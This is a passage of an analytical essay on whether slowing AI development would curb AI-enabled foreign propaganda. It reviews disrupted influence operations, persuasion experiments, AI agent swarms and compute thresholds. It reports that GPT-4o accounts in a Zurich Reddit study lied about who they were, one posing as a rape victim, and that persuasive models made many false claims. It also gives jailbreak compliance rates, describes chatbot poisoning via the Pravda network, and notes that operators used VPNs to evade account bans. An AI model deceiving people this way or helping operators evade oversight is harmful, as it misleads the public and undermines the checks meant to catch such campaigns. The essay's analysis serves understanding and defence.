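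OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the Burke Institute case. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's site and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, including one on migration that the site credited to an Australian food scientist. The institute rejects the charge that it is not a legitimate think tank. Fortune (2026) separately found that the listed experts included people who had died before the institute began and a woman who did not know the site was using her name.

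OpenAI described the other two cases in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the staff in Latin America apparently did not know they were working for Russians. It quotes OpenAI's judgement that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI put the Latin American operation in Category 5 of a six-step impact scale, its highest rating for any operation it has disrupted, while the Burke Institute only just reached Category 3.

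In the most successful of these operations, the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. Such reports are poor evidence of success because their writers want to impress, but OpenAI also investigated the claimed results itself. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. People were persuading editors to run stories long before ChatGPT, though the Iranians used it to help with their pitches.

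Some operators use AI to distribute content as well as write it. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes China-linked accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social media platforms. In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas and to choose which posts each should like, share or answer. None of the service's content went viral. These cases matter more for the fourth premise than machine-written articles do, because a more capable model might do this kind of work much better.

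Other companies have mostly reported how common the practice has become. Google said in January 2025 that Iranian groups accounted for three-quarters of influence operations' use of its Gemini model, mainly for research, translation and drafting. Microsoft counted more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content in July 2025, over twice as many as a year earlier. These figures do not measure how many people the operations reached.

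*Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025), an NBC News story, reports that the analytics company Graphika studied nine influence operations and linked some of them to the Chinese and Russian governments. All nine had adopted generative AI, but they often used it badly.

### Rented models and downloaded ones

A company can close the account of anyone who rents its model. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the operators in both its Russian cases got around this with virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. Between early 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks, which included scammers and hackers as well as propagandists (OpenAI, 2025). It judged that these users were speeding up old methods with its models and had not gained new offensive abilities from them.

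Operators banned by one AI company can return to its models or use another company's. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that OpenAI had exposed a year earlier. The operation returned to OpenAI's models and also made videos with other companies' tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) mentions a Chinese operator who also used more than one AI model. Closing an account delays operators and exposes their plans to investigators, but it rarely leaves them without a model.

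No company can withdraw a model once it has been downloaded, and the developer receives no record of its use. Investigators therefore lose one of their best sources of evidence when an operation switches to a downloaded model, as CopyCop apparently did.

Operators who run open-weight models for privacy have usually had to accept weaker ones. Open-weight models are roughly three to ten months behind closed ones, depending on the test, while someone who rents a closed model can use a new one as soon as it goes on sale. This gap matters little to propagandists, because models have for years been good at writing posts, translating and polishing reports.

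Downloaded models are also easier to misuse, though the difference is not clear-cut. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a report for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, tested eight models with prompts designed to get round their safeguards and recorded how often each produced misinformation that broke the rules.

| Model | How an operator can get it | Misinformation prompts that succeeded |
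|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Rent | 5.75% |
| GPT-5 | Rent | 17% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Rent | 34.25% |
| Mistral Medium | Rent | 47.25% |
| Qwen3-235B | Download or rent | 60.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rent | 71.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Download or rent | 74.25% |
| Huihui AI, with safeguards removed | Download | 80% |

Gemini, which Google hosts, complied with requests for disinformation almost as often as DeepSeek-R1. A propagandist could therefore get compliance from a hosted model, and needed a downloaded one only to avoid being watched. Removing the safeguards made more difference for other harmful content, where the Huihui model complied 74.5% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 30.5%. The test measured only whether models would comply, not whether their false stories were engaging or whether a propagandist could get people to read them.

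### Seeding chatbots with propaganda

Propagandists can also use AI without running a model, by publishing false stories where they will end up in the training data or web search results of other people's chatbots.

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, is the main suspect in efforts to influence chatbots. Joseph Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue said at FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026) that the network had published seven million articles by March 2026, and he thinks its design suggests this is deliberate. Sadeghi and Blachez found that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time (*A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, 2025).

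Bodnar's own study covered openly state-run Russian media. His team asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek neutral, biased and malicious questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About one in five responses cited Russian state media, and the share was higher for more biased questions. At the same event, Leah Siskind of FDD, an American think tank, reported that 52% of answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about three international conflicts cited state-aligned propaganda sources.

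A citation does not mean that the chatbot endorsed the claim or that the user believed it. Some citations also result from limited access to other sources rather than manipulation. Siskind points out that many established news organisations block AI companies' software or charge for access, which leaves chatbots to rely more on free state media. Publishing many articles does not guarantee that chatbots will use them either, since Bodnar knew of no case in which a CopyCop site had appeared in a chatbot's answers.

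This tactic distributes propaganda through chatbots, and it works because American companies have built chatbots that people trust. An operator needs only websites and plenty of text, which old models can write. The companies could reduce the problem without changing the pace of AI development by ranking known propaganda sites lower or labelling them, as Bodnar recommends.

### Operations nobody has exposed

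The known cases may be a misleading sample. OpenAI can see how customers use its own models, but not how they use a competitor's model or one running on their own computers. It could tell that its models had not written the Burke Institute's articles, but another company's model could have. Similarly, Tisler (2026) says in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* that threat reports from technology firms and independent monitors offer a glimpse of foreign tactics.

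Investigators also depend on operators' mistakes. Wack and colleagues could date DC Weekly's adoption of AI partly because its operators published the model's notes. Recorded Future noticed similar mistakes at CopyCop. An operator with a better model, or a careful human editor, would leave fewer traces, so the exposed operations may be more careless than those that remain undetected. Finding few operations that use advanced models is therefore only moderate evidence that few exist.

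Good data on audiences are even rarer. Researchers can count views and followers, but some of those may be fake, and real ones do not show that anyone changed their mind. Low figures are more informative, because an operation that almost nobody sees cannot have persuaded many people, however good its writing. CyberScoop reported that posts sharing articles from Doppelganger, another Russian operation, drew at most a handful of views each in 2023.

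### The American midterm elections of 2026

*Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) cites people familiar with US intelligence as saying that Russia had been the most aggressive online before the midterms of 3 November, and that China and Iran were also active. Foreign operatives had used ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns abroad. Officials feared that operatives would do the same for the midterms, but in mid-October it was not clear that they were doing so.

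Meanwhile, the United States had weakened its own defences. Axios reported in 2025 that the FBI, the State Department and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had each cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign influence operations. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weaker cooperation with states and industry in the weeks before the vote. These cuts made foreign operations harder to catch, whatever models they used, so a lack of reported operations in 2026 is less reassuring than it would have been in 2022.

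The declassified assessment of the 2022 midterms did not come out until December 2023, and the assessment of the 2024 presidential election was still classified in September 2026. According to sources who described the 2024 assessment in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026), Russia, China and Iran all ran influence campaigns, but intelligence officials found no evidence of successful interference. If intelligence agencies are as slow this time, the public will not learn what they found about AI in the 2026 midterms until late 2027 or later.

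## Whether more advanced models persuade people more

Propagandists already have usable models, so a slowdown could deny them only whatever future models would do better.

AI progress might help propagandists write better single messages, hold more persuasive conversations with individuals, tailor arguments to each person, or run many fake accounts at once. Researchers have studied the first three in large experiments, but the danger from coordinated accounts is still mostly a forecast.

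In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, read a message or talk to a chatbot, and then rate the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who saw nothing persuasive. If the control group ends at 50 and the other group at 60, the effect is 10 percentage points. The same effect could result from everyone changing their rating a little or a few people changing theirs a lot.

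### Single messages

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment run in spring 2024 on 25,982 American adults. The researchers had 24 models write 720 messages of about 200 words on ten American political issues. A message from a model of average size, with 38 billion parameters, moved readers by 5.8 points.

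Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns. The effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or about 0.9 points for each doubling. Going from one billion parameters to two billion would add as much as going from 150 billion to 300 billion.

In direct comparisons, neither of the frontier models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. The fitted curve implies that they should have beaten it by about 4.7 points, even at 300 billion parameters, the researchers' low estimate of their size. No model was significantly more persuasive than messages written by people.

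The larger models' advantage seemed to come from basic competence. The researchers scored each message on whether it was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once they took this score into account, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The frontier models of 2024 already had the maximum score, which suggests that larger models would write only slightly more persuasive messages. But the researchers had not trained any model specifically to persuade, so models could become more persuasive than these results suggest.

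### What makes a conversation persuasive

Conversations persuade people more than single messages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. The table compares the effects of different changes.

| Change | Added persuasive effect, in points |
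|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| 10 times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| 100 times as much training compute | 3.2 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive reply, added to open-weight models | 2.3 |
| A prompt that asks for facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring to the individual | 0.4 |

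OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o's post-training therefore increased its persuasiveness more than the fitted curve predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. The curve is less reliable for commercial models, whose sizes and training methods are secret. Among those models alone, the researchers found no reliable gain from scale.

Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, but many of those claims were false. When the newer GPT-4o received the prompt that asked for facts, fact-checking software rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The false claims did not seem to be what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model asked for many facts seems to run out of true ones, and this inaccuracy would not deter a propagandist from using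 it.

Tailoring arguments to each person had surprisingly little effect. The researchers gave models people's opinions and their reasons for them, and in some cases their age, gender, politics and other personal details. No method of using this information increased persuasion by more than a point. This weakens the fear of individually tailored manipulation, although a propagandist with years of someone's private messages would have far more information than these models were given.

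Conversations with AI models can also change how people feel about candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The conversations shifted preferences more than video advertisements typically do. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect might differ in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

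### Making a small model persuasive

The most important result for a slowdown is that a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, was made roughly as persuasive as the far larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues had the small model write 12 possible replies at each turn of a conversation. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicted which reply would change the person's opinion most, and the system sent that one. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9.

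The Russian network CopyCop appears to use models of the same size. If propagandists can make such models about as persuasive as frontier ones, limits on frontier training would do little to make their propaganda less persuasive.

The experiment does not quite show that they can do so without a frontier model, because the second model, which chose the replies, was a version of GPT-4o. An operator who wanted to avoid OpenAI would have to train an open-weight model to choose replies, and would need data on which conversations had changed people's minds. A simpler method, training the small model to imitate 9,000 successful conversations, made no significant difference.

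Open-weight models have improved since then. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared DeepSeek V3.2, which anyone can download, with the newer, closed Claude Sonnet 5. Both argued with people about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. DeepSeek's effect was 0.56 standard deviations and Claude's was 0.82, where a standard deviation measures how widely people's opinions vary. Claude may well be more persuasive, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure, and DeepSeek's effect was already large.

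### Whether newer models do better

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) offers the best evidence that recent progress has made models more persuasive. They tested seven models on 19,145 people in August and November 2025, and measured the change in the share of people who took the model's side. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower, in-state college fees, the August models shifted that share by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Similar tests of older models had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

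Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general capability have substantially increased persuasiveness. Their data allow a rough check of this, because xAI's Grok 4 took part in both rounds while newer models replaced those from the other companies. The table shows each company's model's lead over Grok 4, in points.

| Models in August, then November | Minimum wage | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
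| Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2, then 6.0 | 3.6, then 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 1.4, then 2.9 | 2.1, then 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | −1.0, then 3.8 | 0.2, then 3.8 |

The newer models gained between one and five points on Grok 4 in every comparison. This supports the objection's fourth premise, since an operator who switched to a newer model might persuade more people. But the margins of error are large, and the models argued one side of each issue to everyone in the August round but against each participant's own view in the November round.

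The prompt could affect persuasion more than the choice of model. In November, GPT-5 moved opinion by 20 points when told simply to persuade, but by 11 when told to rely on information. The gap between the most and least persuasive models, averaged over both prompts, was 7 points. The GPT-5 result conflicts with the earlier finding that asking for facts makes models more persuasive, so advice on how to prompt one model may not apply to another.

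*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes another test, by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, in which more capable models were also more persuasive. This correlation doesn't show how much of the difference came from the models' size and how much from their post-training. Larger models and better post-training would both count as AI progress, but a limit on large training runs would mainly restrict size.

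Frontier models now also beat expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of people. The AI models moved opinions by about 14 points, elite debaters by 8 and professional canvassers by 7. The debaters, some of them world champions, had chosen the issues, prepared for hours and competed for cash prizes.

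Much of the models' advantage came from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

Older and smaller models also write much faster than people. Further progress cannot make people read faster, so a future model would need better arguments to be more persuasive. Even so, the 2026 models' effect was about two points larger than the best model's in the 2025 experiments. The two sets of experiments covered different issues, so this is only a rough sign of improvement.

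Changing opinions is also different from getting people to act. In the 2026 experiments, people who talked to Claude gave Save the Children about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who talked to canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI increased signatures on real petitions by more than 10 points. However, the models and methods that changed attitudes most did not consistently produce the most action. A propagandist who wants people to protest or stay at home on election day therefore can't simply choose the model that does best in opinion experiments.

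### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In their election experiments, Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after more than a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their 2026 participants after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

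An operation that persuaded someone in spring would therefore lose most of the effect by an autumn election unless it kept up the conversations. AI makes repeated conversations inexpensive to run, but the target has to be willing to have them.

### People who did not come to be persuaded

People in these experiments had agreed to take part, and many were paid. To study persuasion in ordinary use, Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot in summer 2026. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots quietly argued against their views on basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

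Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The hidden persuasion would shift a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 point, and the open conversation would shift it by 21.

Suitable moments to bring up basic income were rare, even though the researchers had chosen a topic that touches on jobs and money and had added features to encourage economic conversations. Of the people assigned to hidden persuasion, 40% never saw basic income mentioned. People whose conversations offered more openings had over twice as many persuasive exchanges as others, but were no more persuaded. The group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

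The experiment covered one issue and used cautious instructions, and participants knew they might see persuasive material. But the persuader controlled a chatbot that people already use every day, an advantage that foreign propagandists rarely have.

An experiment on Reddit produced a very different result. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions for others to challenge. The accounts changed minds more often than about 98% of human users did. They also lied about who they were, in one case posing as a rape victim. The forum's users had not agreed to take part in an experiment, but they had asked for counterarguments. The accounts therefore did not have to win their attention, and GPT-4o was persuasive enough to change minds under those conditions.

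### Groups of AI agents

The best argument that frontier progress would help propagandists concerns groups of AI agents that run many fake people at once, and it does not depend on more persuasive writing. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about these swarms in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which *Science* published in 2026. Each agent in a swarm keeps its own identity and memory. The agents work towards a shared goal across several platforms, vary what they write, and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision.

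A swarm of AI agents could make an unpopular opinion look common. People often base their beliefs partly on what others around them seem to believe, so a thousand apparently independent accounts might influence someone who would ignore any one of them. The agents could join a community months before trying to influence it, test many versions of a message, and repeat what worked. Varying their wording and posting times would make them harder to catch.

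Schroeder and colleagues compare this with Russia's operation on Twitter before the 2016 American election. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and later research found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that people running accounts by hand could not experiment and adapt as quickly as AI agents.

More advanced models do gain some of these abilities. OpenAI agents worked together in the Hugging Face breach, for example. But agents that can cooperate to break into a system may still be bad at making friends in an online community.

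In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (October 2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect people and AI to run these operations together first, with people supplying local knowledge, credibility and strategy. Experiments suggest that small open-weight models on ordinary computers can make political posts for invented characters cheaper and quicker to produce, though nobody has tested this in a real campaign. Swarms might therefore start with models already available and improve as stronger agents become downloadable.

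An operator with a better model would still need accounts that platforms do not delete, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms to tighten identity checks as AI improves. Capable agents might get round some of those checks, so how much they would help the operator depends on the platforms' defences as well as on the models.

### Whether attention is the real limit

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that generative AI would not greatly increase the influence of misinformation. They argued that producers of falsehoods already make more than people want to read, so making more would not necessarily lead people to consume more. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* summarises their argument that tailoring messages would have little effect because most people pay too little attention to them. Simon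 and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) found that AI did not have the large effects on the 2024 elections that many people had predicted.

Later experiments have changed part of this argument. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that AI can persuade people but thinks getting their attention is much harder. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign, but far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing.

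Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found little sign of AI persuasion in that year's American midterms. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% of them replied. If everyone who replied had moved by 14 points, as people did in the 2026 experiments, the average shift among all the voters contacted would have been 0.24 points (1.7% × 14). A model twice as persuasive would raise that to 0.48 points, but so would twice as many replies.

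Tadepalli also notes that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, less informative than the response rate, because many other things affect elections and the advertisements were not conversations.

But even a shift of a quarter of a point could decide a very close election, and software can contact millions of people cheaply. People are also bringing more of their questions to chatbots, so a persuader doesn't have to find them. Linch adds that researchers cannot ethically use the lies and emotional pressure that a real manipulator would, so experiments may understate what models can do. He still thinks AI's real-world persuasion, broadly defined, is probably below that of the median human professional.

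The argument about attention applies most strongly to unsolicited posts and messages, which are what most known operations produce. It applies less to a swarm whose agents spend months becoming trusted members of a group, because they would be trying to win attention as well as persuade. The large experiments on conversation can't show whether newer models are better at winning attention, since the researchers paid people to listen. A fair test would have old and new models compete for strangers' attention on a real platform, but few universities are likely to allow one after the backlash that led the Zurich researchers to abandon their study.

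## What a slowdown would change for disinformation

A slowdown agreement could reduce the number of new AI models, but it could not recall the ones developers have already released, which are good enough to write propaganda. Propagandists have more to gain from future models in producing convincing video or running large groups of AI agents, so a slowdown would mainly affect those uses.

### The stock and the flow

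A downloaded model doesn't wear out. Its training data doesn't cover later events, but an operator can paste in the day's news, as the people behind DC Weekly did when they had a model rewrite fresh articles. Operators can also change the political slant of a model's output by post-training it. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of propaganda takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP (6 × 8 billion × 100 million). Under the MIRI draft treaty, one of the strictest proposals, monitoring would start at about two thousand times that amount.

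The existing stock of models might still become less useful for disinformation if developers stopped adding to it, because defenders could spend years studying the same models. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had four small models, running on ordinary hardware, play eight political characters and reply to posts from 180 Reddit discussions. The choice of character affected the replies more than the choice of model did. The characters were also so consistent that he thinks investigators could treat unusual consistency as a sign of automation. However, one of the four models also graded the replies. No human readers took part, so the experiment does not show whether people would believe the replies.

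How good the stock is depends on when an agreement starts, because operators would keep everything released before then.

### Why compute limits miss written propaganda

A training threshold does not restrict the use of finished models. Even if it did, written propaganda would fall far below it. According to Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use*, a model needs about two FLOP per active parameter to generate one token. A million posts of 100 tokens each from an 8-billion-parameter model would therefore take:

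2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 100 × 10⁶ = 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, though Epoch AI assumes that chips running chatbots run at only about 10% of their maximum speed. At that rate, one H100 would generate the million posts in four and a half hours. If the model had to read a 1,000-token news article before writing each post, the job would take about two days.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the compute thresholds in several proposed agreements. The bans start at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The lowest monitoring threshold, 10²² FLOP in the MIRI draft, is more than 6,000 times the compute needed to generate a million posts.

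Under the MIRI draft, anyone could keep 16 H100s without declaring them, enough to generate about 85 million such posts a day, far more than any operator could find readers for. Inspectors would be very unlikely to find these chips. Gaming cards can also run an 8-billion-parameter model, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis.

### Video and groups of agents

Video takes far more computing than text. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni timed seven open video models on one H100 in *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (2025). Generating a clip took from less than a second to 31 minutes, and the slowest model's clips were only about five seconds long. In the time one chip needs to write a million posts, it could make eight or nine of the slowest model's clips. Doubling the number of frames in a clip roughly quadruples the compute.

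Even so, 16 H100s could make a thousand of the slowest clips in less than a day and a half, so compute limits would not stop operators from making videos with existing models. A slowdown could still matter by delaying better models, which make more convincing forgeries. One convincing forgery may be more useful to an operator than a thousand poor ones. Negotiators would have to decide whether the limits covered video models. Under the MIRI draft, a company could argue that a video generator qualifies for the exemption for specialised uses.

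Groups of agents can also run on modest hardware. Suppose a thousand agents each read and write a million tokens a day, using a model with 37 billion active parameters, as DeepSeek-V3 has. They would use 7.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, which about nine H100s could supply at 10% of their maximum speed. A model that needed ten times as much compute per token would take almost 90 H100s. The MIRI draft would require the owner to declare a cluster of that size, so inspectors could at least ask what it was for.

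Further AI progress would improve AI agents more than ordinary posts, because agents have to plan, remember what they have said and respond to strangers for months. Slower progress could delay swarms of agents that do this well, though such swarms are still mostly a forecast.

### Four kinds of slowdown

What operators would lose depends on which countries and activities an agreement covers. In the table, E marks judgements based mainly on evidence, and I marks those based mainly on inference.

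| Case | What operators could still use | What operators would lose | What defenders would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States slows alone | All released models (E); new Chinese models, many of them downloadable (E) | Some new American models, and some progress in Chinese models that copy them (I) | Early access to stronger American models (I) |
| The United States and China cap training | All released models (E); finished models that companies release later, and new ones trained below the cap (I) | Larger models that could improve video and swarms (I) | The same larger models, and some of their head start (I) |
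| The cap also covers the release of open-weight models | Existing downloads (E); rented models, until a company closes the account (E); leaked or stolen weights (I) | New models that they could run without anyone watching (I) | New models that researchers could inspect and adapt (I) |
| A full halt, with limits on research | Existing downloads, with small amounts of post-training (E) | Most future improvements (I) | Most future improvements, except in exempt specialised tools (I) |

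All the judgements about losses are inferences, because no government has tried any of these policies.

A slowdown in the United States alone would affect disinformation the least. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so propagandists could still download new ones. Chinese progress might slow if developers there had less American work to copy, but this would not affect propagandists who are satisfied with last year's models.

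Under a joint cap on training, open-weight models could keep improving for months after the slowdown began if the leading developers stopped at the cap while others continued until they reached it. Companies could also publish the weights of models they had finished before the slowdown. The MIRI draft's cap would prevent most of this catching up, because some existing open-weight models already exceed it.

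Restricting open-weight releases would probably affect propagandists more than a cap on training alone, because operators who wanted the newest models would have to rent them and risk exposure. Governments could restrict releases without slowing AI development, so this benefit is not a good reason to limit training. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) points out that defenders can adapt open models to recognise new disinformation tactics, so restricting releases would also hinder defenders.

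A full halt would do the most to prevent better swarms, but the MIRI draft is designed to keep existing AI available to ordinary users, so propagandists would also still have it.

Someone who only wants to reduce foreign propaganda has better options than a slowdown. But most advocates now base their case for a slowdown on other dangers, so a weak effect on disinformation does not by itself refute it. Scher and colleagues mention propaganda as one way AI could help a few people gain extreme power, but their main concern is that humans could permanently lose control of AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "Compute Pause Button" for large training runs, also cites catastrophic and irreversible harm.

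### Whether a slowdown would disarm defenders

Defenders against disinformation also use AI, so a slowdown would delay their access to better models. How much they would lose depends on how much today's models limit their work.

The largest test so far is Community Notes on the social network X. Users write short notes to add context to misleading posts, and X displays a note if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single AI writer produced 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026. AI writers helped raise the daily number of displayed notes by 86% in about a year. Miller and colleagues work for SpaceXAI, the company behind both X and the AI writer, so they have an interest in its success.

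This did not require a more advanced model than today's. The note-writing system uses Grok 4.20 and another Grok model post-trained on Community Notes data. Some of the software around them is much simpler. One filter is adapted from a small 2019 language model, and a basic statistical model withdraws notes that raters seem likely to reject.

Human attention is harder to supply. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings before X will display it, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined posts that X users had asked the Grok chatbot about. People had written 8,018 notes on those posts, but only 18.8% became visible. A better model might write notes that more people liked, but people would still have to read and rate them.

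Independent evidence also suggests that current models write good notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes higher on average. Yet X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. One reason is that X's rules made the AI wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes often arrived later and received fewer ratings. X could change that rule without a new model.

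AI can also correct false beliefs. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had models talk to Americans who believed conspiracy theories, and tested why the models succeeded by removing one possible reason at a time. Beliefs still weakened when participants knew that the AI wanted to change their minds, when its replies were half as long, and when a single message replaced the conversation. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the model to persuade without facts or arguments. The first of their two experiments used GPT-4, which dates from 2023. The researchers suggest that people might persuade about as well if they could supply the same evidence.

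Debunking can work on recent events too, according to *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026). After the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk, conversations with AI increased trust in the official explanation. They did not reduce support for political violence, perhaps because it was already very low. An old model would need current information to discuss such events, which it could get from a web search.

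Propagandists can use the same skill. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers asked people to choose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. Giving everyone a more persuasive model would not necessarily favour the truth.

Better models could help defenders with some jobs. Li and Bakker found little or no advantage for AI notes on posts about AI-generated content. Schroeder and colleagues discuss how a shortage of training data in African languages may limit defences in Mali and Ethiopia. More data and specialised post-training might help there as much as a larger model would, and many slowdown proposals would allow both.

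Swarms could also require better defences. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that helpful swarms could simply cancel out malicious ones, because outrage often spreads better than careful argument and honest groups cannot use deception. They recommend that platforms look for patterns of activity that independent users are unlikely to produce, but they expect attackers to learn to imitate real grassroots campaigns. If a slowdown stopped attackers' agents from improving, defenders would not need to update their detectors as often.

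Defenders would also lose some of their head start over propagandists who use only downloaded models, because open models could catch up once closed ones stopped improving. That head start matters little against operators who are willing to pay for access to closed models.

### What extra time would be worth

If an agreement halved the pace of AI development, abilities that would have arrived in two years would take four. Governments and platforms often need that long to respond. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, entered into force in November 2022, the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The European Commission issued its first fine under the act three years later, in December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data. By then, AI models were better than campaign videos at changing people's political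 opinions.

Platforms can move faster once they decide to act. X started testing Community Notes in January 2021 and took more than four years to allow AI writers. Within ten months of allowing them, one AI writer was producing half the displayed notes.

Extra time helps only if institutions use it. *Written evidence submitted by Nina Jankowicz*, a December 2025 submission to a British parliamentary committee, describes how American politicians dismantled government work on foreign disinformation and attacked the people who studied it. Jankowicz, who briefly led a disinformation board at the Department of Homeland Security, was one of those people. She thinks the United States is more vulnerable to foreign campaigns than it was a decade ago. Delaying the next AI models would have done little to help a government that was closing the offices meant to respond to foreign disinformation.

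Voters may also adapt during a slowdown. Schroeder and colleagues see growing public scepticism towards unverified content. But people who learn to doubt every video may also reject genuine ones, so the extra time could make voters more cynical without making them better at recognising fakes.

### More direct measures

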